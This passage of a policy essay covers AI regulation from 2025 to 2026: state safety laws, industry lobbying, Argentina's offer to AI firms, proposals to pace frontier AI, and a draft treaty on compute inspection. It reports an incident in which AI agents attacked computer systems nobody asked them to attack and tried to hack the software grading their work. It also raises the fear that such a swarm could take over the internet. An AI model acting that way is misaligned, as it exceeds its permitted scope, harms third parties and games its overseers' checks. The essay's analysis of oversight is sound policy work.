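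| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

Salib's prediction was half right. Lawmakers did try again, but the laws they passed require less than the bills that companies had fought. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with the main duties under SB 53, which is far too little to justify moving a laboratory and too little to deter a developer in a race. By Becker's calculation, a firm that would save $50 million from a single violation would still gain even if it were certain to be caught.

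Even so, these laws let a state penalise a company for departing from its safety plan, which voluntary promises could not do. Several leading developers had already published such plans, so the extra burden falls mainly on those that had not. This is the opposite of the displacement argument's first premise, that rules burden careful developers most.

### Federal moves against state laws

Companies that disliked the state laws also asked the federal government to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to relieve developers of the growing number of state rules, and framed the issue as part of a contest with China. The House of Representatives voted in May for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened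 to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

The industry's political spending has grown quickly. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into funds of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

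### What companies threatened and what they did

| Who | Threat or warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | It would leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act | It stayed, signed the code and opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich |
| European executives, June 2023 | Innovative companies would move abroad | Mistral kept its headquarters in Paris |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 would push talent out of California | Newsom vetoed the bill; OpenAI stayed in San Francisco after SB 53 became law |
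| Meta, July 2025 | It would not sign the European code | It continued to operate in Europe |

No frontier developer is known to have moved its research out of Europe or California to escape these laws. A leakage rate cannot be calculated, because the calculation requires dividing by the fall in research where the laws apply, and no such fall is known. There is also no known displaced research whose relative hazard could be measured.

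This is weaker evidence against the displacement argument than it appears. Companies may have stayed because their lobbying persuaded lawmakers to soften or drop the provisions they most disliked, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the original ones. A law that capped training or required a licence for it would be a harder test. The record does show that a threat to leave is poor evidence that a company intends to leave. A company loses almost nothing by making the threat and may win a weaker law.

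One reported threat to leave concerned a corporate restructuring rather than AI safety rules. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to move, and it stayed after completing the restructuring in October.

Some effects of regulation would not show up as a relocation, because a founder might choose another country from the start or a company might drop a project. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews academic papers, journalism and industry reports to find out why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. Legal concerns, such as liability and a lack of guidance from regulators, are one of the six groups of reasons it identifies. The others include cost, technical difficulty and a loss of interest from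 managers or customers. With so many possible reasons, it is risky to blame regulation whenever a project disappears. The displacement argument also tends to overlook that an abandoned project may not reappear in another country.

### Do the leading labs want rules that shut out rivals?

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. The first is exaggerating the danger of AI to obtain strict rules that only the leading labs can afford. Critics could cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading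 fear.

The charge of regulatory capture has gained support as open-weight models have improved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that the large American developers were stressing AI's dangers while low-cost open-weight models from China were taking business from them. The motive is plausible, because a company that sells access to a closed model would gain if the law made it harder to release a comparable one for free.

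Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller developers, and that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups when so many were its customers. The text of the law does exempt smaller developers. SB 53 does not require a start-up with a budget of $20 million to publish a safety plan, whereas a $20 million licence would put it out of business.

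Revenue thresholds do less to protect open-weight development, because they don't help a large company that publishes its models. Once a model is public, its developer cannot withdraw it or stop others from removing its safeguards, so a duty to prevent misuse is harder for that developer to meet than for one that keeps control. Salib records a worry that SB 1047 would burden smaller open-source developers more than big closed labs. But this extra burden may reflect a real difference in risk, in which case the rule could be sound and still benefit the closed labs.

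The companies' behaviour does not fit the first charge well either. OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules reliably shut out rivals. Two years after proposing licences, Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Anthropic fits the charge better because it has supported several rules, but it accepted SB 1047 only after the bill had become less strict.

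### Do they use innovation and China to block rules?

The second charge is that companies invoke innovation and competition with China to avoid regulation that the public needs. More evidence supports this charge: OpenAI's 2022 paper, the defence of Mistral, the campaign against SB 1047, the attempted ban on state laws and the money spent against Bores. The tenfold cut in RAISE's penalties is perhaps the clearest case of a policy changing in the industry's favour.

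Companies reply that they oppose a patchwork of state laws, not regulation itself, and that one national standard would be easier to follow. That preference is reasonable, since a company with customers in every state has to track each new law. But the ban the House passed contained no national safety standard to replace the state laws, and Salib pointed out that the first state law could not conflict with others, because there were none yet. New York later copied much of California's law, as Salib had thought a second state might.

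Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence of what would have served the public interest and what caused the change. Some opponents of SB 1047, including some academics, had no company to protect, and Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing it. Hochul could defend her amendments as a way to match California. These events show that the industry was influential, but they do not prove that it controlled the outcome. Even if it did, the result fell short of strong capture, because the public is probably no worse off with SB 53 and RAISE than with no law.

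### Interviews with experts, and 2,664 public comments

Most research on how AI companies exert influence relies on what informed people report. The 17 experts in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) spoke to Kevin Wei and colleagues before SB 53, the RAISE Act and the new political funds existed. Wei and colleagues counted how many of them mentioned each channel:

| Channel | Experts who mentioned it |
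|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which issues governments discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials inclined to defer | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts show how often experts thought of a channel, not how much it changed any law. Experts who follow lobbying for a living may also be more likely to notice it.

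American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test for "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain an advantage by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, checked the results against comments that people had labelled, and compared different kinds of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

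Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals, and they mostly cited websites. Governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55 per cent of all self-citations, and more of them were civil society groups than businesses.

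The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But it counted trade associations, which often represent the same companies, separately from businesses. The associations cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government documents as individual businesses did. Companies may leave the detailed argument to the associations, so counting only business comments understates what the industry submits.

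Counting citations also cannot show whom regulators listened to. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can meet officials, testify to Congress and fund campaigns without filing a public comment. Agenda-setting, the channel that the experts mentioned most, happens before an agency asks for comments.

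### Argentina's offer

Some governments have tried to attract developers that might leave places with stricter rules. In 2024 an adviser to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said that investing in Argentina would give technology companies a hedge against regulatory risk in the United States and Europe, according to El Cronista's *Milei quiere convertir a Argentina en un centro mundial de inteligencia artificial*. The adviser had recently organised meetings between Milei and OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta.

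Milei made the offer explicit in a 4 June 2026 *Financial Times* article written with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), Milei and Sturzenegger promised a "commitment to keep AI unregulated", a new legal category for companies run by AI agents or robots, and "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment" for AI companies. Milei compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

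The government's draft companies law is more modest. Under article 14 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a company is "automated" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any damage its systems cause. The article does not cover how anyone trains or tests a model.

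The liability rules matter most for safety. Under article 18, shareholders in most companies risk only the money they have agreed to contribute. If an automated company with $1 million in assets caused $100 million of damage, its victims could normally recover at most $1 million. Article 3 lets a court hold the people behind a company liable if it was used to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud, but courts must use this power sparingly.

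Even the original bill relied on people more than Milei's article suggested. Its most autonomous kind of company, which operates through a blockchain, would still need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei answered that a defined category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to pursue. A compulsory label would help officials find these companies, but it would not help them collect money from a company without any.

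The government then made a concession. In August its Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced that it would require a responsible person, either a human or another legal entity, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void.

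### What a developer would gain or lose by accepting

A frontier developer could not use the new category for its main business, because an automated company must be able to run without staff and the developer employs hundreds or thousands of people. But it could set up an automated subsidiary to sell services and limit its losses if those services went wrong. The category would be most useful to a small operator with few assets and little reputation to protect, the kind of developer the displacement argument is about.

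Large developers have more to gain from a separate investment bill, the Super RIGI, which the government sent to Congress in May 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it covers industries, including AI, that Argentina does not yet have or has only on an experimental scale. It would cut income tax on qualifying projects to 15 per cent and exempt their imports and exports from duties, as Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) explains. For a company that plans to import billions of dollars' worth of chips, those terms could matter far more than article 14. They would attract data centres even if every country had the same safety rules, so the arrival of data centres would be weak evidence that developers were leaving to escape regulation.

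Leaving would spare a developer little regulation. Neither California nor New York forbids a developer to train a model, and the European Act applies to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it is based. A developer in Buenos Aires with customers in Paris would still have to test its largest models and report serious incidents. It could escape those duties only by giving up its European customers, and it would still have to persuade scarce specialists to move.

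Argentina's offer would become more valuable if the United States limited frontier training, but Washington could respond by extending its chip licensing to Argentina, as it did to Brazil and four Asian countries in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion. A developer that had moved to Argentina to escape the American limit would then need American permission for its next shipment of chips.

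Milei also cannot guarantee that AI will stay unregulated. His term ends in December 2027, and a data centre takes many years to earn back its cost. Members of Argentina's Congress have already introduced competing bills. One would create a national registry of AI systems and risk-based oversight, according to Morrison Foerster. Another, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would establish civil liability for damage that AI systems cause. Kazakhstan's treatment of Bitcoin miners shows that a welcoming country can reverse its policy within months.

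So far the offer has led to announcements but little construction. In 2025 OpenAI and a local partner, Sur Energía, announced plans for a data centre in Patagonia worth about $25 billion. In July 2026 a columnist in the Buenos Aires Times (2026) wrote that the project "hasn’t moved forward an inch".

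## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would limit how fast a developer can improve its models, which the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 do not do. None of the proposals is law yet, so they have given no developer a reason to move or cheat, and the answers to the four questions can only be predictions. Those predictions matter more than in the earlier cases, because the feared harm could reach everyone and the rival that critics have in mind is China.

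### A request from inside the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. The employees wanted American support for an international effort to create the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI models do the research that produces their successors (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

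The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Companies also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

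### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought it could outpace developers' ability to control their systems. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

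He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
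3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the plan within hours, as did Elon Musk. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and then "Washington called it a hoax". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

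In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the plan became an outline for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and can block both releases and internal training.
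- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Past certain levels of capability, a company cannot train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also considered capping the compute that companies use for AI research. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that he was open to this but preferred to block unsafe models, because a company could then proceed by making its technology safer. The cap would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, but there is no agreed way to measure whether safety has improved enough to match a gain in capability.

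Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period but lets safety and security researchers use the new model during that time. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quoted Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

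A waiting period after each new AI model might gain less time than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The waiting period alone would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, so the capability thresholds would have to produce most of the delay.

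### An accord that is "morally binding"

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

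Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of *Newsweek*'s coverage. A company that broke such a promise would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure could be expensive for a company that needs government contracts or export licences, but it depends on him noticing the breach and caring about it.

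The administration has since gone further than the accord's wording. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes government approval before a model's release as, in effect, the administration's current practice. Trump therefore objects less to government control than to writing it into law.

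### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
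| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval for each advanced model | Government safety standards |
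| Limits on the pace of progress | None directly | None directly | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities, or in the inputs to development |

The SAFE AI Act would also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let the regulator ban fully automated research. The Act would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 6 to 12 months Amodei gave for the arrival of a far more dangerous swarm.

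Republican support is thin. Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with him and two other Republicans as sponsors. According to the think tank FAI, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

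### "If we take a pause"

The argument against slowing AI development predates these proposals. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, estimated in June 2025 that China was only three to six months behind. A month later, he and two other officials introduced the administration's AI Action Plan, arguing that whichever country had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

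In a May 2025 interview, *The New York Times* asked Vice-President JD Vance about a pause in AI development. He said he did not know whether it would be right, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

This argument overlaps with the displacement argument but does not depend on its third premise. Trump, Sacks and Vance are worried about who wins, and a Chinese system that worked perfectly could still give Beijing the power they fear. A supporter of slowing down therefore could not reassure them just by showing that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, or that the risk of an accident had fallen.

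Amodei accepts much of this. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. He disagrees with the White House about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

### Harms that a country can reduce alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, answers the China argument by separating two kinds of harm. A country can reduce some harms by itself. If a chatbot encourages American teenagers to hurt themselves, or a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants, an American rule can protect those people even if China has no such rule. Other harms depend partly on what foreign developers do.

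His distinction means that the China argument does not apply to much of AI law, including most rules on hiring, lending and consumer products. A government might still worry that such rules would slow its companies down, but it could weigh that slowdown against a benefit it was sure to receive.

One objection is that Sunstein's point does not apply to the main risks the 2026 proposals address. An engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond anyone's control could hurt Americans wherever it came from.

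Acting alone could still reduce the risk, although the objection is correct about the category. Suppose American developers have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese developers have an independent 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 14.5 per cent. An American rule that halved the American risk would lower the total to just under 10 per cent if nothing changed in China. The rule would raise the total above 14.5 per cent only if it also more than doubled the Chinese risk.

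That calculation treats the two countries as independent sources of danger. This works for a leaked pathogen or a cyberattack, but less well if the first country to build superintelligence decides what everyone else can do afterwards, because which country finishes first then matters more than the total risk.

### Does deregulation buy security?

Another legal scholar, Gilad Abiri, disputes the China argument on security grounds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries which drop safety rules to get ahead of each other all become less secure. Leads in AI do not last, so a country gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Abiri cites a measured gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The models a country rushes out can also help its enemies spread disinformation or design weapons.

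The evidence that leads are short supports arguments both for and against slowing down. If rivals catch up within months, the leader gains little from moving fast, but it will also lose its lead sooner if it slows down. A gap in test scores is also a poor measure of the United States' advantage in chips, which is much larger.

Abiri is more persuasive about security itself. A rule that makes a developer protect its model's trained parameters from theft slows the developer somewhat, but it also preserves the developer's lead, since a rival that steals the finished model catches up at once. Amodei cited better protection of these parameters as one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay. Rules against misuse also keep foreign attackers from using American models. A requirement to wait 60 days does neither on its own, so Abiri's argument supports some of the five principles better than others.

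Abiri also argues that clear rules can help innovation and that investment flows towards regulated markets. This is weaker evidence, because strictly regulated markets tend to be rich ones that would attract investors anyway.

### A rival with rules of its own

China regulates AI more strictly than the phrase "China continues" implies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States had no comparable federal law when China introduced these requirements.

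But the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, and they are mainly about content and social stability. They could delay the launch of a Chinese chatbot without delaying the research behind it. A laboratory could pass every assessment and still automate its research as fast as its chips allowed. China's official AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control, but it is guidance rather than law.

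These rules are evidence that Beijing is willing and able to restrict its technology companies, as it did with Bitcoin miners, but weaker evidence that it would restrict a project it considered vital to its security. The Soviet Union controlled its scientists closely while running a secret weapons programme.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends using the countries' existing AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. Neither the hotline nor this joint work would slow anyone down immediately, but a later agreement would need both.

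### What a slower leader does to its followers

An American slowdown would cause leakage only if it led Chinese developers to do more research than they otherwise would. They could hire researchers who leave American companies, or attract investors who expect better returns in China. But a shortage of chips limits how far they could expand. They also could not easily use computing power left idle in American data centres as long as Washington controlled access to it.

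An American slowdown might even reduce Chinese progress. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to distil or steal. This would make the leakage rate negative, as in some of the climate models. Lifland and colleagues do not estimate the size of the effect, which would shrink as Chinese developers made more discoveries of their own.

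Even with no leakage, a slowdown uses up part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated would use up between one-third and just over two-thirds of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September would use up all of it. To gain that much time and stay ahead, the United States would have to slow China as well, through an agreement, tighter export controls or less distillation and theft.

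Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes this the main objection to Amodei's plan. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

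The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is therefore partly about how hard the safety problem is. The United States can safely act alone if a few months of work would solve the problem, but if it would take ten years, a domestic slowdown is useful mainly as a step towards a treaty.

### Catching a developer who cheats

A company could cheat during a waiting period in several ways. It could secretly use its new model for research, or claim that the model was not "significantly more capable" than the last one. Boeing employees similarly planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. A company could also use any exemption for safety research as cover, since work that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too.

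Amodei's plan relies mainly on embedded evaluators to guard against this. With an employee's access, they could see which model the researchers were using and talk to them. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had already embedded METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. But a company that chooses its own evaluators may choose lenient ones, and Boeing's authorised representatives often kept quiet about what they saw. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on the company for their jobs. The independent organisations in the other two bills would need protection from the commercial pressures that Bova and colleagues found in their model of private regulators.

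Mandatory reporting helps if a company fears being punished for not reporting. Under Amodei's principles, companies would have to disclose serious incidents, and evaluators inside a company could report any that its managers had hidden.

The power to block a model deters a company more than a fine does because the company could lose the prize, like the firm barred from a race in the earlier example. All three bills give the government some form of this power. It would work best against a company that had to release its model to earn money. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research could benefit from it before any release, so the SAFE AI Act also requires tests before internal use.

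None of these measures would detect a developer that had never declared itself, because evaluators can only inspect a laboratory that has let them in. To find a hidden developer, a government would have to track something that every frontier developer needs, and the best candidate is compute.

### A draft treaty with inspectors

The most detailed plan for doing this across borders is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. Scher and his colleagues drafted the articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Lifland lists their proposal among the deals he would like the US government to pursue.

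The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's extra duties begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, who would also monitor chip factories. The parties would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

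The limit of 16 undeclared chips is low enough that one small hidden cluster could not break the training limit in any useful time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

A cluster of a thousand H100s could reach the limit in about a month while drawing little more than a megawatt of electricity. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is 660 times that number. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all the world's AI chips, including many that have disappeared from their owners' records. But a model trained just above the limit would be far weaker than today's frontier models, so a small violation would not be a disaster. To reach 10²⁶ operations in the same month, a cheater would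 have to hide 100,000 chips and the power supply of a large factory.

If one party suspected another, it could ask for an inspection of an undeclared site. The draft also protects whistleblowers, who would matter most for banned research, because monitoring electricity use would not reveal a scientist's new algorithm. Other parties could take "protective actions" against a state or group that was developing superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty. These would usually begin with sanctions and similar pressure, but as a last resort could include cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centres.

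Such threats might deter a small country from offering developers a refuge. They are much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. The treaty would have to rely on each of these two countries preferring mutual restraint to a race, and on inspections fast enough that neither could gain much by cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint can collapse when detection is slow, even if both sides fear disaster. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

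### Followers, published models and cheaper training

The proposals rest on different assumptions about developers they do not control. Most of these are implied by how the rules would work.

| | Developers outside the rules | Open-weight models | Falling training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Export controls keep them behind for long enough | Models already published are too weak to replace the ones held back | Regulators notice when a new company reaches the frontier |
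| The three bills in Congress | They stay behind, or need American customers | The government can stop a dangerous model before anyone publishes it | The regulator keeps its tests and standards up to date |
| The draft treaty | They join, or cannot obtain enough chips | Nobody outside a monitored facility has the chips to improve them very much | Governments can restrict research and lower the limits before training becomes too cheap |

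Open-weight models are the hardest problem for the domestic proposals. An American regulator could stop an American company from publishing a model, but could not recall one that a Chinese company had already put online. Anyone with enough hardware could use that model to speed up research without waiting 60 days. How much this matters depends on the gap between the best published models and the best closed ones. A slowdown that applied only to closed American models would narrow that gap, unless much of the progress in open models came from distilling those closed models.

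Any rule that counts operations weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, and AI that speeds up research could shorten this. Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research on better algorithms, the part of their treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check. Amodei's thresholds measure what a model can do, so a developer would not automatically avoid them by using less compute. But someone has to test the model first, and a small company that had never built a frontier model might not know it needed to call the inspectors.
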